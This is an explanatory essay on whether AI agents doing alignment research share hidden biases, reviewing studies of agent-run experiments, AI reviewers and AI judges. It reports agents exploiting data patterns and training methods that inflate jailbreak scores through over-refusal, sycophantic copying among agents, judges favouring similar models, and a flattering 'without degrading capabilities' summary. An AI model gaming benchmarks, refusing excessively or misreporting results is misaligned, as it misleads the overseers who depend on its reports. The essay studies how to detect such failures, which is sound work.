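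This is direct evidence that copies of one model tend to make the same choices in alignment research. The forum could explain some of it, since one agent's early success might attract the others. But in development runs, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of ideas before any experiment began, when there was no early success to copy. Self-training was heavily over-represented there too, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew without removing it. These development runs were informal, however.

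The agents' narrow range of ideas slowed their progress but probably didn't bias the results much, because a remote evaluator scored each idea and would give an unhelpful favourite a low score. Wen and colleagues left the ideas to the agents but decided themselves how to measure success. In the honesty experiment, the training method is what's being tested, so an agent that always proposes the same method may miss a better one. But how to score refusals is part of the test, and always scoring them the same way may lead the agent to misjudge every method it tries.

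The shared choices that could have biased this study were therefore mostly human ones. The agents developed their methods on a single set of chat data, so hundreds of hours of experiments depended on it. Wen and colleagues tried two methods on other data. The better one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The other recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less reliable for code. When Wen and colleagues tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they hadn't adapted it well, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models used to develop them.

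A new test doesn't help if it has the same flaw as the old one. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, and one agent exploited this without using the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had reserved harder problems to check whether methods generalised, but methods that exploited patterns in the data also passed that check. The harder problems had the same pattern as the training data, so success on them was not independent evidence that a method worked.

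### Ten failures, one favourite method for each

Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), gave agents a wider set of problems. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a *jailbreak*. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks.

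People again decided how to measure success. They picked the failures, target models, benchmarks and formula for combining the scores, and they kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. They also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke misbehaviour in conversation and another grades the result. The agents chose the training methods and built the training data.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on the reserved benchmark. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. They also beat proposals from 28 human safety researchers, although the humans, unlike the agents, could not test and revise their ideas.

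Across all runs the agents proposed 1,601 methods, and for each failure one type of training dominated. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues call this a "method monoculture".

The researchers also tested whether human ideas would lead the agents to try more varied methods. For jailbreaks, some teams started with five different human proposals, one per agent, while others started with a single shared proposal or none. Variety was measured with *Shannon entropy*, which is 0 bits if all recent methods belong to one family and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight. Teams with five different proposals started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared one, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of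 the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, roughly equivalent to a 92:8 split between two families. The teams given human ideas did not score higher either.

Wen and colleagues had found that different starting points helped, so the two studies appear to conflict. The earlier comparison had only one team of nine in each condition, so chance may have affected the result. The later one used seven runs of each kind, but on only one failure. Its agents also had a survey of existing research, written by other Claude agents, which could have steered every team towards the same methods.

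Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence mainly to the dominant literature, and the human proposals fit this explanation. The best human idea for reducing deception used the same basic mechanism as the agents' best method, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it. The preference may therefore reflect the field bias F more than the executor bias E. If so, asking more human researchers for ideas would not have added much variety.

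The uniformity did lead the agents to miss a better method in at least one case. Chen and colleagues ran two further searches that accepted a method only if an AI judge rated it surprising enough. For power seeking, the search produced a method that did much better in the Petri audits than the one from the ordinary search. For sycophancy, it produced a method that did worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training.

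### How far does an objective benchmark reach?

In reply to Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues write that flawed human judgement can let an automated researcher's errors through on some tasks, but that here "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This answers part of the problem well, because writing that might persuade a reviewer cannot raise a benchmark score. The agents also never saw the test questions, and they had to write down each method before they learned its result.

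But a person still has to choose the benchmark, and the results of Chen and colleagues' own experiments depended heavily on that choice. They ran three teams of eight agents on jailbreaks and scored each team on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap to a perfect score on the three benchmarks. When they tested each team's winner on the measures it had not optimised, the average change was close to zero.

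Together, the three teams produced 405 scored methods that passed the study's other checks. A laboratory that used only one of these benchmarks could have collected more than a hundred favourable results, all scored objectively, without making models more resistant to jailbreaks in general. This is close to a real version of the ten-paper example. The results share the assumption that the benchmark represents jailbreaks, and another hundred results on the same benchmark would not test that assumption. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should optimise as many benchmarks as possible.

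Chen and colleagues also had to deal with refusals, and rejected any method that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 29%. In a later run, agents worked on ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring method reached 48 points but broke the rule, and the best permitted one reached 21.6. Without the rule, the study would have reported more than twice the improvement, for a model that refused too many harmless requests. Both scores are objective, and the rule exists only because someone anticipated the problem.

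A rule can also be too weak. In the ten main runs, Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it significantly lowered the model's score on any of three tests of general ability. One of these, IFEval, measures how well a model follows precise instructions. The winning methods lowered this score in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. All ten passed because, with 200 prompts, a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as significant. Chen and colleagues disclose this and write that the rule excludes a collapse but doesn't certify that abilities are unchanged.

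Ten drops in ten runs are unlikely to be chance, even though some runs used the same model and so shared a baseline score. The rule tested each run separately and found no significant harm in any of them, so all ten passed. In its summary of the study, Anthropic wrote that Claude had found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". Nobody hid the drop, but the summary relied on a defensible statistical choice that, applied to every run, missed a consistent decline.

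The honesty experiment has a close counterpart in this study. For deception, the agents optimised on three benchmarks, all from MASK, so someone had to decide how to score a model that evades the question. That decision affected the scores of more than 150 methods. The designers clearly considered the issue for hallucination, where they told agents that refusing or hedging could not raise the score. But if they handled evasion badly for deception, the error would affect all of those scores.

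The Petri audits provide a partly independent check, because nobody used them to choose the reported methods. In the deception audit, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the agents' benchmark ranking scored 5.4 and the top method scored 5.7, so the higher ranking made no measurable difference in the audit. This comparison covers only four methods for each of two failures, so it can't establish a general pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from the same model family as the agents, also both held the audit conversations and graded them.

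The experiment closest to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues used no public safety benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, the best result had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The scores came from Petri, so the measure of whether the training had worked depended on an AI model's judgement. That model may be more consistent than a human reviewer, but it can still repeatedly err in the same direction.

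The reply also leaves someone to combine the evidence using fallible judgement. A benchmark can show that a method raises a score, but someone has to decide what ten higher scores imply about a system's safety. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. If such training would remove them, all ten results would lose their value at once. A laboratory that counted them as ten independent reasons for confidence would repeat the mistake in the ten-paper calculation. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

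### When the agent chooses the data and the test

Agents make many more of the important choices when the question is open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The first question, the only one close to alignment, was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

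The human researchers set the question, a six-day limit, a $3,000 budget for model use, and general rules about the research process. Each agent chose its own hypotheses, data, measures and sample sizes, and decided what its results meant. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' two papers as if for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The two agents failed in similar ways. Each started with reasonable, ambitious hypotheses, which the reviewers said resembled their own early ideas. They then tested these on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the results were weak, and wrote papers about negative findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches in 14 hours and, when they failed, concluded that no such detector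 was possible. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

Many of these choices are mistakes rather than defaults, because a competent referee would not defend them. But if every agent made them, they could affect a literature in the same way as a shared default. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to support a more attractive claim. Instead, the agents had usually abandoned attractive claims in favour of negative findings. This bias would be cautious in many fields, but in safety research a negative finding can be the reassuring one, as when a study looks for deception and finds none.

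Suppose a model deceives its user on 1% of prompts, and an agent tests it on 50. The chance that the agent sees no deception is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If ten agents each used 50 new random prompts, the chance that all ten missed it would be less than 1%. But if all ten used the same 50 prompts, the chance would still be about 60%. Ten papers reporting no deception would then be no stronger evidence than one.

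Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the tabular-data question with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. Many of the same problems appeared, including experiments that were too small and a paper that reported a negative finding without a new contribution. But GPT-5.6 Sol found and used data that had changed in the real world, whereas Opus had mostly created the changes artificially. It also used up its budget in just over two days, while the Opus agent finished with 59% of its budget unspent. Comparing the two runs makes it obvious that using artificial data was a choice, but it doesn't expose the problem of small experiments, because both models ran them.

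The original authors could spot problems that both models shared because they had spent months on the same question. But their judgement may have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. The evidence comes from five runs, two of them pilots.

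None of these projects is a many-analyst study of an alignment question. Chen and colleagues ran many teams on the same jailbreak problem, but the teams all used the same model and could not choose how to measure success. Kirgis and colleagues let the agents choose the data and measures, but compared only two models on one question about tabular data.

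## Can AI reviewers catch a default that they share?

A laboratory could have an AI system review each study before relying on its results. Such reviewers find many mistakes, but defaults are hard to find by reviewing one study at a time. A perfect reviewer would reject every paper with a mistake in it and accept all the others. It would still accept all hundred honesty papers that use score A, which counts refusals as "did not lie", because no single paper shows that the other 99 made the same choice.

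A reviewer with its own preferences might help. If it would have used score B, it may ask for both scores, and the first paper would then show that they conflict. If it insists on B alone, the literature gets a different default. If it would also have used score A, it has no reason to question the choice.

### Review and imitation among 150 agents

Gao and Xiao tested AI review on their 150 agents after the first round of analyses. Two AI reviewers, one running Sonnet and one running Opus, read each report, rated it from 0 to 10 and described the main weaknesses of its method. The agents then revised their work, and 42% of them changed a measure. But on all six questions, the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11%.

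The revisions had no common direction. On trading volume, 41% of agents moved towards the median estimate and 40% moved away. Across all six questions, 28% moved towards the median and 36% moved away. The reviewers could persuade an agent that its measure had weaknesses, but every alternative has weaknesses too. They were also unlikely to question the trend line, since the same two models had used one in all 150 first analyses.

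In the last stage, Gao and Xiao showed every agent the five highest-rated reports and asked for another revision. This time many estimates converged. Among agents that ended up with the same kind of measure, the spread of estimates fell by 80% to 99%. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to variance ratios, the measure used in the top-rated reports.

Trading volume is the best evidence that this was imitation. Of the agents that had counted dollars, 87% switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the groups were still about as large as in the first round (90 counting dollars and 60 counting shares), roughly 119 of the 150 agents switched measures, yet the number counting shares rose only from 60 to just under 100. A good argument for one measure would have moved agents in one direction. Gao and Xiao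 found no analytical reason for the swap and suspect sycophancy.

Agreement reached this way is weak evidence of which method is right, because it comes from five reports and the AI reviewers whose ratings selected them. If 150 agents copy five reports, their results provide at most about as much independent evidence on the choice of method as those five. If the reviewers prefer a measure for a bad reason, the last stage spreads that preference to all the agents. Gao and Xiao used one round of review and simple instructions, so a more careful procedure might do better.

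### An auditor that was also an analyst

Bertran and colleagues used AI review to accept or reject work, not to improve it. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that ran the analyses, and they instructed it to act as a journal reviewer.

| Model that ran the analysis | Rejected, neutral instructions | Rejected, all instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 18% |
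| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 26% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 48% |

The auditor rejected 18% of Claude Sonnet's runs and 48% of Qwen3 Coder's. Sonnet may have done better work, the auditor may have favoured work like its own, or both. We can't distinguish these explanations using one auditor's rejection rates, so a second auditor from another model family has to judge the same runs. The last two rows here are invented.

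| Auditor | Accepts Claude Sonnet's runs | Accepts Qwen3 Coder's runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (measured) | 82% | 52% | 30 points |
| Qwen, if the gap is all quality | 82% | 52% | 30 points |
| Qwen, if the gap is partly favour | 72% | 62% | 10 points |

In the last case, the average gap of 20 points would be the difference in quality that both auditors see, and the other 10 points would come from the match between auditor and analyst. Even with this design, if both auditors overrated Claude's style of analysis, the calculation would count their shared bias as a difference in quality.

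Under neutral instructions, the auditor rejected Haiku's runs as often as Qwen3 Coder's, so it doesn't seem to simply favour Claude models. But Haiku is the smaller Claude model and may have made more mistakes, which could hide some favouritism.

A fair audit can also make a literature more uniform. Suppose Claude Sonnet and Qwen3 Coder each run half of the studies under neutral instructions, and 95% of Sonnet's studies pass the audit compared with 71% of Qwen's. Sonnet's share of the literature then rises from 50% to about 57%. If Sonnet's work is better, the average paper improves, but a larger share of the remaining papers also reflects Sonnet's defaults.

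### Do AI judges favour models like themselves?

Other researchers have run the missing comparison on a different task. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge which of two answers was better. Every family judged every pairing, in both orders, and no model judged its own answers. They write the support that judge j gives to candidate c as

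support = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

where μ is the overall average, a_j is the judge's general generosity, b_c is the candidate's quality and γ_jc is the extra support due to that particular match. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families mixes b with γ. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4 points), mostly because Qwen's answers were better. Comparing different judges on the same candidate removes b. Yi's answers then got 49.7% of the support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. All four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

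Relatedness may matter less than similarity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge whether written answers from 39 models were correct, with no answer key. The same questions in multiple-choice form gave each model's real accuracy and its similarity to the judge. They define similarity as

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

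The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two such models that are each right on 60% of four-option questions would agree on 0.6² + 0.4²/3 = 41% of them. If the models being compared agree on 70%, their similarity is 0.49. This baseline ignores differences in difficulty between questions, as does the simple baseline that Jo and colleagues criticised.

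All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After adjusting for the models' actual accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, but their multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51%.

This can happen without any favouritism. A judge that shares a model's misconception will mark the model's wrong answer as right, and a reviewer that shares a default with a paper's executor will likewise accept that default as correct.

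The judges in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and some of their faults are weaker in newer judges. Awuni and colleagues found that 55% of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that this position bias has almost disappeared from the newest judges. All five 2026 language-model judges in that comparison still had a bias related to answer length. Judges' preference for similar models may have changed too, so its size in 2024 is a poor guide to its size now.

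### More judges with the same blind spot

A panel of judges reduces the errors that its members don't share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the calculation ignored shared errors.

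Copies of a single judge improve a panel less than the same number of independent judges would. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), predictions that treated the copies as independent missed the panel's real accuracy by a median of 8 to 9 points on two benchmarks, while predictions that allowed for correlated errors missed by less than one point.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a bias that AI judges share. It compared models' self-descriptions with AI and human judges' ratings of samples of their behaviour. The AI judges' ratings tended to match the self-descriptions in a way that the human ratings did not. This matters for alignment research because, in a study of honesty, such judges could appear to confirm a model's claim to be honest when human readers of the same samples would not.

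### Opposite conclusions that pass review

AI reviewers from another company, or human reviewers, would avoid some of these problems. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tried both. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents four disputed questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, and told the agents to hold one of two opposing beliefs about each, but did not ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

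The two sides often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. They even differed on immigration data that the researchers had shuffled to remove any real relationship. Alizadeh and colleagues had found almost no shift from a similar instruction, but they averaged all of an agent's estimates, while Miao and colleagues looked at the one result each agent chose to report. In the Miao study, the two sides had nearly identical results in the first round, diverged over the next nine, and differed most in the results the agents chose to report.

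An AI agent first repaired faults in the reports' statistical inference. GPT-5.4, from a different company, then judged whether each analysis had an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of 160 reports (86%), with no significant difference between the two sides. Reviewers with PhD-level statistical training answered the same question about 40 of the reports, without knowing that an AI had written them. Each report had three reviewers, and 31 of the 40 (78%) were passed by a majority.

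It is less clear whether the AI and human reviewers would catch the same faults. The AI's verdict matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%). If the AI also passed 86% of these 40, verdicts unrelated to the humans' would have matched about as often.

Both kinds of reviewer read a summary about as detailed as the methods in a published paper. They never saw the other 99 statistical models, so they couldn't tell that the agent had picked a convenient one. A reader of all the reports would at least find two sides that disagree, but if every executor has the same default, there may be no disagreement to find.

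An AI reviewer from another company sometimes objects to a choice that the author's model takes for granted. Later in their project, Gao and Xiao had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol independently repeat the grading of possible analyses for their ten management papers. It agreed with the Claude graders on 66% of 334 matched options. Agreement was 74% on statistical technique but only 60% on what to measure and on whom, the kind of choice involved in scoring refusals. Gao and Xiao also compared a third model's grading on four papers. All three models agreed on the one paper where textbooks settle the main dispute, but split on the other three papers, which had been picked because the first two models disagreed. Such a disagreement can reveal that a choice exists if someone records it instead of just following the reviewer.

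### Mistakes that AI reviewers find

AI review works much better when the reviewer can check a claim against something other than its own judgement. In the ten-paper project, a separate agent checked the analysis code before anyone relied on the results. It recorded five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and 41 other major ones. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test. Another had built a placebo test, which should find no effect, but the real effect leaked into it. Both tests would have produced plausible numbers, and the AI reviewer caught both problems before the human reviewers did. Claude models both wrote and reviewed the code, so shared training did not stop the reviewer from catching these errors. The reviewer could read the code line by line and recompute a sample of the results.

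The auditor used by Bertran and colleagues could likewise compare each reported number with the output in the run's record. This check matters because some analysts in the pilot runs invented all their results, and others recalled the published findings of the red-card study instead of analysing the data. The full record also helped the auditor detect selective reporting. It rejected more than half of the runs with instructions to search for support, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions. An executor with a fixed default leaves no evidence of this kind in its record.

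The auditor still missed some cases of one simple error. In fewer than 1% of analyses, the analyst confused the direction of the effect and declared a hypothesis supported when the estimate pointed the other way, or unsupported when the estimate agreed with it. Bertran and colleagues corrected these errors with a program that compared the sign of each estimate with the prediction.

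## How could a research community detect a bias common to all its studies?

Reviewing papers one at a time rarely reveals a shared default, so a research community has to compare its studies with something else. It can do this in five ways, of which keeping better records takes the least effort and having people redo some of the work takes the most. Each of the five misses some kinds of bias, and only tests with a known answer can reveal a bias that every executor has, human or AI.

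### Record who ran each study, and how

A useful record includes the executor's name and exact version, the instructions it received, the tools and shared code it used, the code it wrote, and the option it took at each analytic choice. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose their exact prompts just as they disclose code and data. With such records, anyone can test whether results vary with the executor.

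Suppose one AI system has run 60 studies of honesty training and another has run 40, and the measured gains have a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between the two systems' average gains has a standard error of 5 × √(1/60 + 1/40), or about 1 point. If one system's defaults add 3 points to its results, this comparison has about an 84% chance of detecting it. But a difference would not prove that the defaults caused it, because the laboratories with the best training methods might prefer one of the systems. Assigning systems to studies at random would solve that problem.

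The record has to include the code because written reports leave out many choices. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) used language models to extract the analytic choices from 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the red-card data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had run all the AI analyses, which came from the project by Bertran and colleagues. From the reports alone, this method recovered about 64% of the decisions in the code for the AI analyses and 53% of those in the code for the human analyses.

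A form with a fixed list of choices would also miss some analytic decisions. Bertran and colleagues sorted their analysts' decisions into a prepared set of categories, but a third of the 1,120 decisions fit none of them. Balaji and colleagues found that 60% of the most common decision points in their own chart had no counterpart among those categories. Even the name of the model that ran a study may not identify the version used, because a developer can repoint the name to a newer one. Balaji and colleagues therefore record the exact version every time they call a model.

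Records are most useful when one choice accounts for most of the disagreement. In Gao and Xiao's experiment with 150 agents, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variance in the trading-volume estimates. For market efficiency, no single choice explained more than 17%, so a reader of the records would have had to consider several choices together.

If one AI system runs every study, the records contain no results from another system to compare with its own. A laboratory could compare results before and after it switches to a new version, but Huang and colleagues found similar choices in four successive OpenAI models. If the average result stays the same after a switch, both versions may have the same default.

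### Rerun a sample of questions with other executors

A laboratory can create the missing comparison itself by drawing a random sample of its past questions, giving the same brief to models from several families, and running each model several times. It can then split the variance in the results into variance between families and variance between runs of the same family.

Suppose three families, X, Y and Z, each run one question ten times. Their mean results are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.10, and the standard deviation within each family is 0.10.

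- The overall mean is (0.50 + 0.46 + 0.10)/3 = 0.353.
- The three family means differ from it by 0.147, 0.107 and −0.253.
- The variance of the family means is (0.147² + 0.107² + 0.253²)/2 = 0.0485.
- Random differences between runs contribute 0.10²/10 = 0.001 to this, which leaves a between-family variance of about 0.048.
- The within-family variance is 0.10² = 0.010.
- The between-family share of the total is 0.048/(0.048 + 0.010), or about 83%.

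This share is an estimate of r, the error correlation between two runs from the same family. At r = 0.83, ten runs from one family carry as much information as 1.2 independent studies. The standard error of the overall mean is 0.04 if all 30 runs are treated as independent, but 0.13 if the three families are treated as the independent units.

The 83% is a rough figure because it comes from only three families. If they are a random sample from a larger population of model families, a 95% interval for the share runs from about half to more than 99%. Narrowing that interval would take more families, since more runs per family would hardly change it.

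This calculation shows that the families differ, but not which one is right. The true value could be near 0.48, 0.10, or something else. If it is 0.10, X and Y share a large error. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The calculation also can't detect an error that all three families share. If a flawed benchmark adds 0.2 to every result, the corrected means are 0.30, 0.26 and −0.10, and both variances stay the same.

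The next step is to find the choice that caused the gap. If X and Y count refusals as "did not lie" and Z does not, the laboratory can rerun X with instructions to score refusals as Z does. If X's mean falls to about 0.10, that choice explains the gap, and people can decide which scoring method suits their question.

To detect a general bias, a laboratory should spread its runs over many questions, because a bias on one question may not hold across others. A model family whose estimates are 0.1 too high on half of all questions and 0.1 too low on the other half adds no net bias to a literature. Bertran and colleagues' experiment is a template for such a test, since it combined every data set with every model and every set of instructions. It found that the effect of the model depended on the question. Under the same instructions, the models often differed substantially in how often they declared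 the hypothesis supported on two of the data sets, but much less on the election survey.

Agreement between model families is harder to interpret. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, took the research questions of 20 published studies based on an American cancer registry. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each analysed every question without instructions on method. In the 39 reports that covered a comparable period, an AI judge found no central conclusion that contradicted the published paper. The simplest explanation is that the data clearly support those conclusions, but many of the papers are well known, so the models may have learned the conclusions in training. The judge was also GPT-5.6 Sol, which had written about half of the reports.

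### Look for options that no run takes

Rerunning a study can reveal a default only if at least one rerun departs from it. If every rerun counts refusals as "did not lie", the community won't see what happens when they are counted differently. It can look for untried alternatives by listing the available options and checking which ones its studies never use.

ForkSCOPE builds its list from finished analyses. It divides each script into separate decisions and merges those that do the same thing under different names. It then assigns two options to the same fork if one competent analyst could not use both in the same script. It extracted 3,946 decisions from the 223 analyses and reduced them to 777 options at 317 forks. The work cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis.

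The exact counts are unreliable, since repeated runs of the grouping step on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 forks. But when Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the chart from scratch, all 40 of the common forks, those that more than ten analyses had reached, appeared again.

To measure how evenly analyses split at a fork, Balaji and colleagues use an *effective number of options*. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of analyses that take each option, then

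effective number of options = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

On this measure, an even split between two options gives 2. For trading volume, Gao and Xiao's Claude agents split about 60:40, which gives 1.9. Among the Codex agents, 34 of 35 made the same choice, which gives 1.06. Balaji and colleagues used a version of this measure to find 17 forks that many analyses reached and on which they were clearly divided. A search for shared defaults would instead look for forks that many analyses reach and where nearly all take the same option. Most of these forks will be harmless, because everyone has a good reason to agree. Someone has to run the rare option to find out whether it changes the result.

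A chart of finished analyses shows only the options that at least one analyst chose. Including different kinds of analysts can add missing options, which is one reason to chart human and AI analyses together. In this case, adding the 19 human analyses did not greatly change the chart, which suggests that the AI analysts faced much the same decisions as people did. However, 19 analyses are too few to show which options people favour.

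In their ten-paper project, Gao and Xiao instead had an AI agent list the options before anyone ran them. The agent proposed 138 to 266 options per paper, across 10 to 28 analytic choices. A second agent graded the options and chose the method for testing significance, and then a program ran combinations of the valid options. This produced 1,755 specifications across the ten papers, at a median cost of $56 per paper.

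The results differed greatly between papers. In one, all 216 specifications gave an effect in the published direction, although a typical estimate was about half the published size. In another, 78% of the 108 informative specifications gave an effect in the opposite direction. The published text often did not discuss the choices that mattered most. Five papers included an explicit reassurance, for instance that a certain choice did not affect the results, but their own data did not support it.

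The same procedure could test a default shared by a hundred AI-run studies. If their conclusion holds only when refusals count as "did not lie", comparing results across specifications would show this, even though all hundred studies agree. One such comparison could reveal more about the default than another hundred ordinary studies.

But the procedure never tests an option that no agent proposes, a limit Gao and Xiao acknowledge. For one paper, the Claude agents included a particular adjustment for existing trends in every specification. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole procedure, it never proposed that adjustment, and the published conclusion held in 46% of its specifications, compared with 10% of the Claude agents' specifications. In every case that Gao and Xiao observed, a missing option made a conclusion look more robust, though they note that an omission could also make one look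 less robust. They recommend combining proposals from several models.

The enumeration can also leave some defaults untested. The agents varied only the four to eight choices they judged most important in each paper and fixed the rest at one valid option. If they wrongly judged a choice unimportant, every specification would contain the same default.

Two independent lists of analytic options give a rough estimate of how many options both lists miss. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the size of an animal population, by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. If one model lists 40 options, another lists 35, and 28 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 35/28 = 50. The two lists together contain 47, so about three are missing. This estimate will be too low if both models tend to overlook the same options, which is the kind of bias the community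 needs to detect.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that AI systems do differ in where they look for problems. Six AI analysts, built on four models, checked 579 findings from the cancer studies for alternative choices that would seriously change the result. Together they flagged 55 findings, 41 of which were flagged by only one analyst. Liu and colleagues conclude that the analysts complement each other, but many of the flags may have been false alarms, which would also rarely coincide. A coauthor with medical expertise examined ten flagged cases. Nine did not show that a defensible alternative would seriously change the finding, and the tenth needed further review. The search covered only findings that an AI agent had fully reproduced, so it excluded those whose published methods were too vague to follow.

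### Test executors on problems with known answers

A test with a known answer can detect a bias even if every executor shares it, because it compares an executor's answer with the correct one. The procedures described so far compare executors or options only with one another.

The simplest known answer to test against is "no effect". Rewolinski and colleagues took 11 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question, and shuffled every column independently, which keeps each variable's values but destroys the relationships between variables. They ran GPT-5.2-Codex 100 times on each real data set and 100 times on its shuffled version, with the same kinds of small changes and the same scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes) as in their red-card comparison.

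They applied two checks. The first asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The second asks whether the agent answers differently when the data contain no relationship. It measures the overlap between the two distributions of answers:

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_shuffled are the densities of the answers on the real and shuffled data. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of answers never coincide and 1 if they have the same distribution. Rewolinski and colleagues required the overlap to be below 0.2.

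| Data sets | Average answer on real data | Overlap with shuffled data | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reliably yes | Below 0.2 | A yes is well supported |
| 5 | No | Above 0.2 | A yes is not supported |
| 1 | Reliably yes (55.8) | 0.28 | The yes may not come from the data |

A yes was therefore not well supported in 6 of the 11 data sets, although a single run could produce one in any of them. Repeated runs on the real data would have revealed this in five of the six, because the average answer was already no. Only the sixth, which was about schools, required the shuffled version. Its average of 55.8 was slightly higher than the 53.5 for a data set about mortgages, which passed both checks with an overlap of 0.10.

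Most of these classifications settled within five runs, but the three least clear cases needed far more. Asking an AI system to estimate the uncertainty was no substitute for repeating the analysis. On shuffled data, its estimates of how often a repeated analysis would give a more positive answer correlated at only 0.18 with the actual frequency.

When the agent found strong relationships in shuffled data, it had usually misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. Neither is a default. Gao and Xiao found a closer case in one of their ten papers. That study assigned its treatment at random, so they could redraw the assignment many times to simulate experiments in which the treatment had no effect. The paper's specification should have given an average estimate of zero in these experiments, but the average was about four-fifths of the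 published estimate. A different specification brought the average back to zero and reduced the estimate from the real data by about 40%. Repeating the original specification on the real data would have given the same biased estimate each time.

Rewolinski and colleagues also planted effects of known strength by building artificial outcomes in which the other variables explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation. As the planted effect grew, the agent generally answered more positively, except on two data sets where the question asked about an effect in the opposite direction.

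A laboratory could adapt the no-effect test to the honesty experiment by giving the executor two identical copies of a model and describing one as "trained". Any average gain for that copy over many runs would indicate bias. The test would detect an executor that words its prompts more carefully for the supposedly trained copy, but not the refusal default. Identical copies refuse equally often, so score A (the share of answers that are not lies) and score B (the share that are honest) would both correctly show no change.

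To catch that default, the laboratory needs to plant a flaw, for example by training a model to dodge questions, like the trained model in the earlier example with 1,000 prompts. An executor that uses score A would report a 12-point improvement in a model that its designers had made less forthcoming. The test works only because someone suspected that refusals mattered and had decided that dodging a question is not honesty. People still have to make that decision, because planting a flaw determines how the model behaves but not what counts as honest.

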